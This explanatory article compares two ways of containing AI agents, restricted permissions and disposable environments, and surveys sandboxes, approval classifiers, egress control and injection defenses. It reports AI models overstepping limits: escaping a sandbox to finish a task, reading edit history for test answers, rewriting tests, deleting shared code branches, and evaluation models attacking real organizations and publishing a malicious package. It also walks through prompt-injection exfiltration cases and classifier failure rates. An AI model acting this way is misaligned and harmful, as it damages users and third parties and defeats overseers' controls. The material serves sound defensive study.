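# Disposable environments or restricted permissions: two ways to contain autonomous agents

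## What are the two ways to contain an agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by running code and calling tools, the programs through which it edits files, fetches web pages or sends messages. Containing an agent means limiting the harm it can do, however badly it behaves. The two broad ways to do this are restriction, which limits the actions, data and systems open to the agent, and disposability, which lets the agent act freely in an environment that its owner can easily destroy and rebuild from a known good copy. Both ideas are older than AI agents. Restriction comes from the computer security of the 1970s, and disposability comes from the way engineers learned to run cloud servers around 2011. Most of the current debate is about coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run software for a developer.

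### One repair, two set-ups

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program that has failed a test, a short piece of code that checks whether the program does what it should. The agent has to read the source code, run the test, change a few files, perhaps download a missing library, and run the test again. It does all of this in an environment, which is the machine, files, processes and network connections in which the agent's code runs.

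Suppose the environment is her own laptop. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with operating systems and points out that coding agents run by default with the user's full authority. That includes access to her private documents and her credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let their holder act on other systems), which have nothing to do with the test. So she restricts the agent: it may write only in the project folder, must ask before running an unfamiliar command, and may contact only the site that hosts the library. This last rule is a form of egress control, which governs the outside destinations that code may contact. If the repair goes wrong, the damage is limited to what her rules allowed, but it is on her laptop, and she has to find it and clean it up.

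Or she starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, copies the project into it and gives the agent full permissions there. The agent can install any software, overwrite the system's settings or even wipe the disk. Once the test passes, she copies out the changed source files, reviews them and deletes the machine. If the agent breaks the machine first, she can delete it and start another without knowing exactly what broke.

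The virtual machine is a sandbox, an environment with an enforced boundary between it and the systems around it. The mechanism that enforces this separation, called the isolation boundary, can be a virtual machine or a container. A container is lighter and isolates a group of processes, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. The agent's blast radius is everything it could damage or disclose if it behaved as badly as its access allows. Some of that may lie outside the sandbox. If the agent publishes a new release of the program during the repair, or deletes a record in a shared database, it has changed external state, and deleting the virtual machine does not reverse the change.

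### Sources of harm and kinds of loss

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) sorts the dangers by where they start. Some start with the user, who may mean harm or may order a destructive command without understanding it. Some start with the model. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and have looked through a project's edit history for the answers to a coding test. The rest come from outside attackers, who may break into the software around the agent or plant instructions in material the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection.

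All three could happen during the test repair. The developer might tell the agent to bypass a check that annoys her. The agent might rewrite the test so that it passes whatever the program does. The library's documentation might contain a hidden instruction to send her keys to a stranger. Neither set-up stops the agent from faking the test, because it can edit the project folder in both. If the agent works in a virtual machine, the developer will copy the faked test out with the rest of the work unless she notices it.

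The kind of harm matters as much as who causes it. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, divided security violations into the unauthorized release of information (disclosure), its unauthorized modification (corruption), and the denial of its use to people entitled to it (unavailability). Security specialists usually call the corresponding goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability the CIA triad.

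A reset removes corruption and unavailability inside the environment, but it does not undo disclosure, because the copy is somewhere else by then. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that canceling an agent's action does not remove data already copied. Disclosure is also the loss that its victim is least likely to notice. Restoring shared files can also erase other people's work. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility, gives the example of a file edit that a saved copy can reverse, but only by erasing what a colleague has written since.

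Restricted permissions have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. An agent that cannot read the keys cannot disclose them, which matters because disclosure cannot be undone. But if the agent is allowed to write to the project folder and fills it with rubbish, the restrictions cannot restore the folder.

The source of the harm therefore affects the choice. If a careless user or a model's mistake wipes the disk, replacing the machine undoes nearly all the damage. An attacker more often wants to steal something, and a reset can't undo theft, although it does remove an attacker who is still in the machine. Restrictions work best when the harm is easy to foresee. It is harder to write rules for a model that looks for unexpected routes to its goal than for a user who often deletes the wrong folder.

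### Restriction: confinement and least privilege

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is the classic statement of the problem. It describes a customer who runs somebody else's program, the service, on confidential data. Existing techniques could keep the service away from the customer's other files, but could not stop it from passing on the data it had been given legitimately. A leak would also be harder to detect than a wrong answer, because it would generally leave the customer no evidence. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it can transmit information only to its caller.

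Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with obvious ones, such as writing a file where the service's owner can pick it up or sending a message to another program. Less obviously, the service could encode data in the bill it sends, or open and close a file in a pattern that another program detects by trying to open the same file. It could also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that a program running alongside can read the message from the slowdown. Lampson called this last kind of route, which nobody meant for communication, a covert channel.

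Total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program, would be enough to stop every leak. Lampson judged this "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can leak. A more workable rule requires any program that the confined one calls to be either trusted or confined too, and lets the confined program's own caller control whatever goes into the remaining channels. Enforcing this could take substantial resources, so a customer might settle for limiting how much data the covert channels can carry. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

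The agent repairing the test is like Lampson's service. It needs the source code, and that code could leak through the connection the agent needs to download a library.

Saltzer and Schroeder turned experience of this kind into eight design principles. The best known is least privilege, which gives each program and user only the access the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Another is fail-safe defaults, which has the designer start with no access and list what to permit. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because people soon complain when they lack access they need but may never report having too much.

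Preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement. To prove that a system meets it, one has to show that its designers anticipated every possible threat. When Saltzer and Schroeder wrote, nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so they offered their principles as warnings rather than guarantees.

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) treat the model as an untrusted user and the software around it as the kernel, which must check each of the model's actions. They examined four agents of the OpenClaw type, open-source assistants with access to a user's files and accounts, and found that several protections failed in practice. In all four, the check on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text, which operating systems avoid by separating privileges. Li and colleagues checked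 agents for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found 65 missing, most of which were protections.

Least privilege assumes that someone can say in advance what the job requires. OpenReplay, a software vendor, argues on its blog that nobody can do this for coding agents, since a single task may legitimately install packages, write to arbitrary places and run code that the agent generated seconds earlier. This is a fair objection to a list of approved commands but a weak one to coarser limits, because repairing the test never requires access to the developer's tax returns.

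### Disposability: from cattle to throwaway machines

The other tradition began as a way to cope with breakdowns. Around 2011 Randy Bias, who worked in cloud computing, was struggling to explain to customers how rented cloud machines differed from the servers they were used to. According to *The History of Pets vs Cattle* (Bias, 2016), he came across a presentation on databases by Bill Baker that compared one kind of server to a pet and the other to a herd of cattle. Bias borrowed the comparison and added an emphasis on disposability. A pet is a server, such as "Bob the mail server", that people build by hand, and when it fails everyone drops what they are doing. Cattle are numbered servers that automated tools build and replace when they fail.

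Bias was thinking of failures, but Sounil Yu, a security specialist, turned the idea into a security doctrine. TechTarget's *Experts say CIA security triad needs a DIE model upgrade* reported the case he made at the 2020 RSA Conference, a large industry meeting, for building systems that are distributed, immutable and ephemeral. He argued that each property reduces the need for one part of the CIA triad (confidentiality, integrity and availability). Losing one machine hardly affects availability when a service is distributed over many. If nobody may alter a system once it is running, integrity is simple to police because every change is a bad sign. Information that expires quickly needs little confidentiality. Yu's example in a later talk was the login code on a security token, which anyone may photograph because it will be worthless in about thirty seconds.

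Yu bases this on a view of risk as likelihood combined with impact. Protective measures make a successful attack less likely, but new vulnerabilities keep appearing and attackers keep improving, so he thinks likelihood is largely outside defenders' control, while impact depends on how they design the system. Kelly Shortridge, another security specialist, had made a related argument in 2019. According to InfoQ's *How to Integrate Infosec and DevOps Using Chaos Engineering*, she advised teams to expect their security controls to fail, and pointed out that an intruder cannot count on keeping a foothold or stolen data on a disk that its owner will soon destroy.

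The argument about confidentiality transfers poorly to agents. Unlike an expired login code, source code keeps its value after the virtual machine holding it is gone, and an agent may need only one request to send a copy elsewhere. A short-lived machine therefore makes data ephemeral only if the data has no value outside it. Yu acknowledges that some systems and data will always be pets, which need traditional protection.

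Developers who run agents in throwaway machines apply the same idea on a smaller scale. Stapelberg (2026), in *Coding Agent VMs on NixOS with microvm.nix*, wanted to run a coding agent without reviewing every command, so he set up a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly, with none of his personal files in it. If malware compromises the agent, he writes, "I can just throw away the VM and start over." He runs Claude Code inside the VM with its permission prompts off.

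The programmer who writes as Razvan calls this position "containment over constraint". In *Stop babysitting your AI agent!*, Razvan argues that permission prompts and lists of forbidden commands operate inside the environment they are supposed to protect, and that configuring them becomes a second project. Razvan prefers to put the agent in a virtual machine and let it delete everything there. Running agents with permissions bypassed seems to be spreading, with or without the virtual machine. Another developer's blog, safnet (2026), describes it as the new norm, though that is one person's impression.

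### Where the two approaches differ

Razvan's full advice is "don't restrict what the agent does. Restrict what it has." The second sentence describes least privilege. The tool he built to apply this advice permits only approved internet domains, exposes only the folders that the user names, and passes in only selected credentials. Every disposable environment also depends on a restriction, because it has to isolate the agent from everything outside. Stapelberg's machine is safe to throw away because the agent inside it cannot reach the rest of his computer.

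Lampson's first requirement was that a confined program "must be memoryless", unable to carry information from one call to the next, because a service with a memory could collect one customer's data and pass it on later. Rebuilding an environment from a clean copy is a crude way to meet that requirement.

The two camps disagree about where to put the effort. Both need rules at the boundary about what enters, what leaves and what the agent can contact. Someone who favors restriction also writes rules for which commands the agent may run inside, which files it may change and when it must ask. Someone who favors disposability writes no rules for the inside and instead makes everything there replaceable. Anthropic, a vendor, observes that a tight perimeter allows looser oversight within it. The camps also disagree about where the boundary should be. Docker, which sells container software, objects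 in *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* to sandboxes that enclose only the agent's own process, because the agent repeatedly needs access to the host to install packages or run code, and each time it interrupts the user for permission.

Many systems combine the two. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts Codex-style agents, which run each task in a separate cloud sandbox, with Claude Code, which uses graded permission modes, but treats the designs as complementary. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of the software around coding agents, describes sandboxes and then adds that execution "must also be permissioned".

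A disposable environment can be long-lived. In *Code And Let Live*, published in January 2026, Kurt Mackey of the cloud company Fly.io declared that "ephemeral sandboxes are obsolete" and ended by announcing the time of the disposable computer. The essay is a sales pitch for machines that last until their owner deletes them, but the two statements are consistent. Fly.io's machines appear in a second or two and return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of their state, in about one second. An agent can keep its installed software for months on a machine that its owner could still lose at any time without much harm.

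Whether the owner can still accept losing the machine depends on what has built up there. Mackey uses an application to manage his children's devices. It had been running on one of these machines for a month, and he saw no reason ever to stop it. By Yu's reckoning, that machine is turning into a pet. Restoring a checkpoint would bring back the software, but not whatever the application had recorded since the checkpoint.

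Stapelberg's set-up has a smaller version of the same thing. He shares two writable folders between the virtual machine and his computer, one for the project and one for Claude Code's settings, and both outlive the machine. He needs the project folder to keep the agent's work, but resetting the machine doesn't undo what the agent writes there or sends over the network. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for agents that saves state before any destructive action, has the same limit. For emails, published messages and calls to other companies' systems, it relies instead on rules that apply before the agent acts, including a human's approval.

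## How do restrictions on an agent work, and where do they fail?

A rule can stop an agent's action before it starts, while it runs, or when data leaves the machine. Coding agents usually face several checks, each using different information. Suppose the agent repairing the developer's test finds that her laptop lacks a library the project needs, and proposes a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) to install it. But an attacker has tampered with the library, so its installer runs a script that copies her cloud keys and sends them to the attacker's website.

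### Approval by the user

The oldest check on an agent is requiring the developer's approval. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them, a problem called approval fatigue. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often when it went off course.

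Most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an approval rate of 97%, but it also describes an experiment that provides better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic published the result while promoting an automated alternative. Even so, the real refusal rate would have to be several times higher for permission prompts to be a reliable safeguard.

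People seem to use their judgment when the decision is big enough. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and some users have saved rules that approve any command that runs Python, which in practice approves any action.

A permission prompt also fails if it appears too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had consented. In the simplest case, an attacker could put a command in the settings of a project the user downloaded, and Claude Code read those settings at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder.

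The developer with the tampered library would probably approve the installation, because the command names a library that her project lists and the theft happens in a script she never sees.

### Approval by a classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. The agent can immediately read and search files and make edits inside the project folder, which the developer can review and reverse through the project's saved history. Auto mode still applies the user's own narrow rules but ignores broad ones that would allow any code to run. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each action. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, with instructions to err toward blocking. If it decides to block, it reasons through the case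 and decides again.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but neither the agent's explanations nor the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore can't talk it round, and an attacker's hidden instructions don't reach it. Anthropic measured its errors on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 from real use) | Overeager actions missed (52 from real use) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic) |
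|---|---|---|---|
| Quick judgment alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is a dangerous step that goes beyond what the user authorized, usually taken to be helpful. The second stage cuts wrongful blocks about twentyfold but lets through more than twice as many overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't authorized it to overwrite the project's history.

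If the classifier misses 17% of overeager actions and its misses are independent, the probability that at least one of ten overeager actions gets through is 1 − 0.83^10, or about 84%. This is not the risk of a single session, because an agent may take a great many ordinary actions before it has taken ten overeager ones. Independence is also doubtful. A classifier that has misread the user's permission once will probably misread it again in the same session, which would concentrate the misses in fewer sessions. The sample of 52 actions is also small enough to fit a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%, which puts the ten-action figure somewhere between 60% and 97%.

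Other tests give very different rates, mostly because they use different actions. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. It missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test of 128 scenarios, such as deleting old branches or canceling a job, that varied how precisely the user specified the task. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had permitted. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the account is secondhand and another AI model did most of the labeling. But the result fits Anthropic's explanation of the misses, because a vague request makes it hard to tell what the user has permitted.

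The tampered library would probably pass this check too. Auto mode makes a standing exception for installing packages that the project already lists.

### Rules in the operating system

Both kinds of approval depend mainly on a command's text. An operating system sandbox limits what the running program can do, regardless of that text. Claude Code's sandbox, which uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, lets a command read files but write only inside the project folder, and blocks network access by default. The same limits apply to any program the command starts, including the library's installation script.

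Within these limits the agent can work without asking, and Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. The user therefore gets both stronger protection and fewer interruptions, which is rare in computer security. The 97% approval rate reported in August 2026 gives little reason to think that people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Under these rules, the installation script can't plant anything in the developer's start-up files. It can still read her keys, because the sandbox permits reading, and only the ban on network access stops it from sending them out. A stricter rule could hide the keys as well. Such rules matter most when the user gives the bad instruction, because a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes has none to detect. In an internal exercise, an Anthropic employee fell for a phishing email and ran a prompt that got Claude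 to send out cloud keys in 24 of 25 attempts.

The sandbox can also fail. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a tired user or a persuasive injected prompt can get that process to run a command unsandboxed. File rules are also easy to get slightly wrong. If the software checks a path before following symbolic links (entries that point to another location), a link inside the permitted folder opens files outside it.

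### Egress control and the Cowork leak

The developer must allow some network access so that the sandbox can download the library. She can limit that access with an egress allowlist, a list of permitted destinations. A proxy, which is a program that relays the sandbox's traffic, blocks connections to any other destination. If the list contains only the site that hosts the library, the script cannot post her keys directly to the attacker's website.

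Data can still leave through a permitted destination, as Anthropic learned from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folder the user selected. Its list of permitted destinations included Anthropic's API, the interface programs use to access the company's models and services, because Cowork can't work without it.

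The attack began with a malicious file in the user's folder. The file contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and called the API's file-upload function with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the list, and the files went to the attacker's account.

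The virtual machine's isolation held throughout, but the designers had wrongly treated the list of permitted internet services as a list of safe places. Each service offers many functions, and an agent allowed to contact it can use any of them, under anyone's account. This is an instance of Lampson's confinement problem. Anthropic now suggests thinking of each entry on the list as a grant of capability.

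Anthropic's fix was a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to the API only if they carry the session token issued to that machine. The proxy has to be inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. This fix was fairly neat because Anthropic controls both the agent and the service. A developer who lets an agent access a public code-hosting site doesn't control the site. She would need a proxy that inspects each request and permits downloads but not uploads, and she would have to know which of the site's functions can carry data out.

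### Policies over tool calls

Many agents act mainly through tools with named functions and defined arguments, such as one that sends an email to a given recipient, and a policy can refer to these functions and arguments directly. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages to be posted to Slack, a workplace chat service, so a language model proposes a wider policy that allows reading mail and posting to Slack. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

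Adding permissions to an agent's policy is risky because the need for more access can come from either a legitimate task or a planted instruction. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each proposed policy with the old one. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, while any that add permissions need approval from a person or under a standing rule the user has set.

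Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

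In these runs, Progent approved every widening automatically, to simulate a careless user. This is a hard test, but it meant that the solver's guarantee had no effect, and the low rates depended on a language model that seldom proposed a harmful rule. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every widening, successful attacks on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of policy changes needed review, so approval fatigue should be milder than with a prompt for every command, though the person may still approve a change without reading it.

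*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write, and that Progent does not prevent attacks on the agent's text, such as a planted instruction that falsifies a summary. Such policies also work poorly for a shell, a single tool whose argument can be any program. A rule can match the command that installs the library but cannot control what the installer does next.

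Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, borrow a stricter approach from operating systems called mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to every program and the programs cannot change it. Their system, SEAgent, gives every agent, tool and database a security label in advance, tracks how information moves between them, and blocks forbidden paths or asks the user about them. In a smart home, such a rule could stop an agent from opening the front door because of a message left by a guest. SEAgent blocked every attack in two benchmarks while matching the task success of an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier design that isolates each tool, lost up to 34% of task success.

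Agents can apparently exceed their authority without an attacker prompting them to, contrary to what Ji and colleagues assume. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes two overeager agents, one that misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, and another that attempted changes to a live database.

### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes how the agent plans. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of all job applicants sent to Julie on Slack. One model, which receives only this trusted request, writes a short program that fetches the records, has a second model summarize them, and sends the summary to Julie. The second model has no access to tools. If one of the records contains an instruction to email everything to an outside address,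 that instruction may distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

This protects the order of the steps but not the values that pass through them. An attacker might still corrupt an address that the program looks up in a document. So the interpreter that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a policy and allows or denies the call (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

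Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which agents delegate work to one another. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without it and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. They had switched off the policies on values, so the improvement came from separating the plan from the data.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also built an attack that gets past this separation. In the applicant example, a coordinating agent placed the finished summary inside a written instruction to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction as a trusted request, including the attacker's sentence, and planned an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to the outside address. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the data became trusted when it passed from one to the other. They prevented this by sending data and instructions between agents through different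 channels, after which the attack rate on the benchmark was 0.0%.

Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes task performance with CaMeL as comparable to an unprotected agent's, but Shi and colleagues list lost usefulness as a drawback, along with the need to rebuild the agent around CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their multi-agent version lowered task success, though only modestly with the strongest models.

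Some loss of usefulness may be unavoidable, because users often want an agent to take instructions from what it reads. Alice's email, for example, was a list of instructions. When an agent repairs a test, its next step depends on the error message, but a CaMeL program can choose only among branches written before the message arrived. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a tool's documentation is outside text that has to change an agent's behavior if the agent is to use the tool. The paper compares the problem to programs that load new code while running, which remain difficult to secure.

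### Closed tests with an open connection

A restriction also has to be switched on. After OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents. In these evaluations, a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of the runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but they did not need to escape because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, had left the connection open.

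One of the fictional companies shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. This was the same kind of attack as the tampered library in the developer's example, but an agent carried it out. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also reached the internet from a misconfigured test at Irregular, and that one of them had exploited a real site whose name matched a fictional target.

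Known break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but this rate doesn't measure how often connections were open. The count was also incomplete, because Anthropic's first search had missed a fourth incident, from January, which it disclosed in September. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Saltzer and Schroeder remarked that people rarely report having too much access. That applies here, since the open connection didn't interfere with anyone's work and nobody complained. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach by July had not noticed the intrusions either.

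The sentence about having no internet access did not restrict anything, and may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic first said that the models had believed the systems were part of the exercise. After further analysis, it softened that claim, saying that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real.

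In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each challenge can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen. Prompts should phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment.

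However, an incomplete instruction is of little use. In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its prompt named the networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. The institute identified 19 events in which models from two companies went beyond the exercise. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within roughly an hour of detection.

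### Least privilege when needs are unknown

Official guidance still starts from least privilege. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tells developers to limit the tools available to each agent. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology advises organizations to give agents only the access a task requires and never administrator rights. These are recommendations, not yet enforceable rules. Six agencies, led by Australia's national cyber security center, have also published guidance on adopting agentic AI.

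The main advantage of restricting an agent's access is that it doesn't require knowing the cause of the danger. A key that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the danger comes from a careless user, a misbehaving model or an attacker. Christodorescu and colleagues studied 11 real attacks and found that excessive access contributed to several, including data leaks from Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code. This suggests that narrower access would have helped, but most of the 11 also involved an unsafe flow of information, which narrower access does not always prevent.

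It is still hard to know in advance what an agent will need. The developer of a phone app can list its permissions because the app does a fixed set of things, but an agent's permissions have to be worked out from the user's request. Christodorescu and colleagues use the example of an agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. It should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change while the agent's working memory contains text that strangers may have written. Wiping the memory first would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

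Ji and colleagues run into the same difficulty. By their definition, an agent exceeds its privileges whenever it acts outside the minimal set of actions for its task, but they acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed, handwritten policies soon become outdated as an agent's plans change. They propose creating a temporary agent for each task, giving it only the data the task seems to need, and discarding it afterward. A policy engine adjusts what data to share based on the outcomes of earlier tasks. Making the agent disposable also makes it easier to restrict, since an agent that exists for one task needs fewer permissions than one that serves its user for months.

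Permissions that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing each agent's permissions separately misses what agents can do through one another. For example, if one agent can edit a document that another uses to decide which payments to approve, the first can influence payments through the second.

Broad limits avoid much of this difficulty. If the sandbox hides everything except the project folder and the software needed to run the test, the tampered installer can't read the developer's cloud keys, even though she never imagined such an installer, but it can still read the source code.

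## How does a disposable environment work?

A developer who relies on a disposable machine can let the tampered installer run and then delete the machine. This protects her only if the installer can't get out and the next machine starts clean.

### From image to deletion

A disposable environment starts from an image, a fixed copy of a file system that contains the operating system's files and the software the agent will need. Someone builds the image from a list of instructions, such as "start from this version of Ubuntu, then install Python". To create an environment, the sandbox software adds an empty writable layer on top of the image and starts the machine. Everything the agent changes goes into that layer.

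For the test repair, the developer then adds the project's source code and a description of the task. The agent installs the library, edits files and runs the test without asking her. When the test passes, she exports the changed files and deletes the environment. As Docker's *Storage drivers* explains, deleting a container deletes its writable layer and leaves the image unchanged, so the next container starts from the same files as the first.

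How she delivers the inputs determines how much the deletion can undo. Docker's *Architecture* describes two main ways to do this in Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents on a developer's own computer. The usual start command makes the current folder on her laptop available inside the sandbox, so the agent edits the real files. In clone mode, the agent can read but not change the original project, and it works on a private copy inside the sandbox. She collects its changes through Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of source code. If she deletes the sandbox before collecting them, she loses them.

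Deleting the sandbox does not undo damage to a mounted folder, and the same is true of the project folder that Stapelberg shares with his virtual machine. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) says that after a deletion there is "nothing to roll back on your host", which holds for clone mode but not for a mounted folder.

The developer also has to remember to delete the sandbox. A stopped sandbox keeps its installed packages and the agent's history, so she could easily use the same one for months. Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs Claude's code in a container on Anthropic's servers whose files last for one session, so the user doesn't have to delete them. The container can't reach the user's own files, which keeps the possible damage very small, though Anthropic acknowledges that this also limits how much Claude can do.

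### Copy-on-write

Copying a whole operating system for every task would be slow and waste disk space. Sandbox software usually avoids this with copy-on-write, which copies a file only when a program first changes it.

Suppose the image contains two files, settings.txt and notes.txt. When the agent reads settings.txt, the file system looks in the writable layer, finds nothing there, and returns the version in the image. When the agent changes one line, the file system first copies the whole file into the writable layer and then alters the copy, which hides the original from then on. Deleting notes.txt is less straightforward, because the image is read-only. Brown, in *Overlay Filesystem*, the Linux documentation for this technique, explains that the file system puts a marker called a whiteout in the writable layer, and the marker hides the file below it. If the agent also creates a file called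 result.txt, the layers look like this:

| File | Image | Writable layer | Visible to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| settings.txt | Original | Changed copy | Changed copy |
| notes.txt | Original | Whiteout | Nothing |
| result.txt | Nothing | New file | New file |

Discarding the writable layer brings back both original files and removes the new one. Nobody has to know what the agent did, because the software doesn't reverse the changes one by one.

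Many environments can share one image, since none of them can write to it. In a demonstration by Docker, five containers started from the same 7.75-megabyte image, and their writable layers took up no space because they hadn't written anything. But Brown warns that if two environments share a writable layer, the result is undefined. Copy-on-write is slow the first time a program changes a large file, because changing even one character means copying the whole file.

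The image consists of layers, one for each step of the recipe that changed a file. A later layer can hide what an earlier one contains but can't remove it. If one step copies in a password and the next deletes it, the password is still in the image.

### What separates the agent from the host

Deleting the environment is of little use if the agent has already escaped. How hard it is to escape depends mainly on which kernel handles the agent's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network.

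In an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles system calls. Linux can hide other processes from the container and refuse some requests, but the agent's code still makes its calls to the same kernel that enforces these limits. gVisor's documentation describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise", because a flaw in any permitted call could give an attacker control of the whole machine. Permitting fewer calls helps, but only if someone can work out which ones the agent's programs need, which is the familiar difficulty with least privilege.

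gVisor, which claude.ai uses, puts a second kernel in between. It runs as an ordinary program on the host and reimplements much of Linux in Go, a language that prevents many common memory errors. If a program in the sandbox asks for its own process number, gVisor looks the number up in a table it keeps for that sandbox and returns it, and the host's kernel never receives the request. Other requests do need the host's help, in which case gVisor makes a limited call of its own and never passes the original through. To escape, an attacker has to exploit both gVisor and the host's kernel, which share no code. One drawback is that programs can't use any Linux feature that gVisor hasn't reimplemented.

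A microVM has its own complete kernel, and the processor's hardware isolates it from the host. Control passes to the host only at certain events, which a program called the hypervisor handles.

| Isolation boundary | Kernel that handles the agent's system calls | What an attacker has to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | The host's kernel |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor's, specific to the sandbox | gVisor and then the host's kernel |
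| MicroVM | The virtual machine's own | The hypervisor or the hardware separation |

An agent with full administrator rights in a microVM controls the kernel there, so any protection that depends on that kernel is lost. Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms, and Anthropic says that only the outer two would still work if an agent took full control inside the machine. Anthropic relies on those two and deliberately kept the other four minimal.

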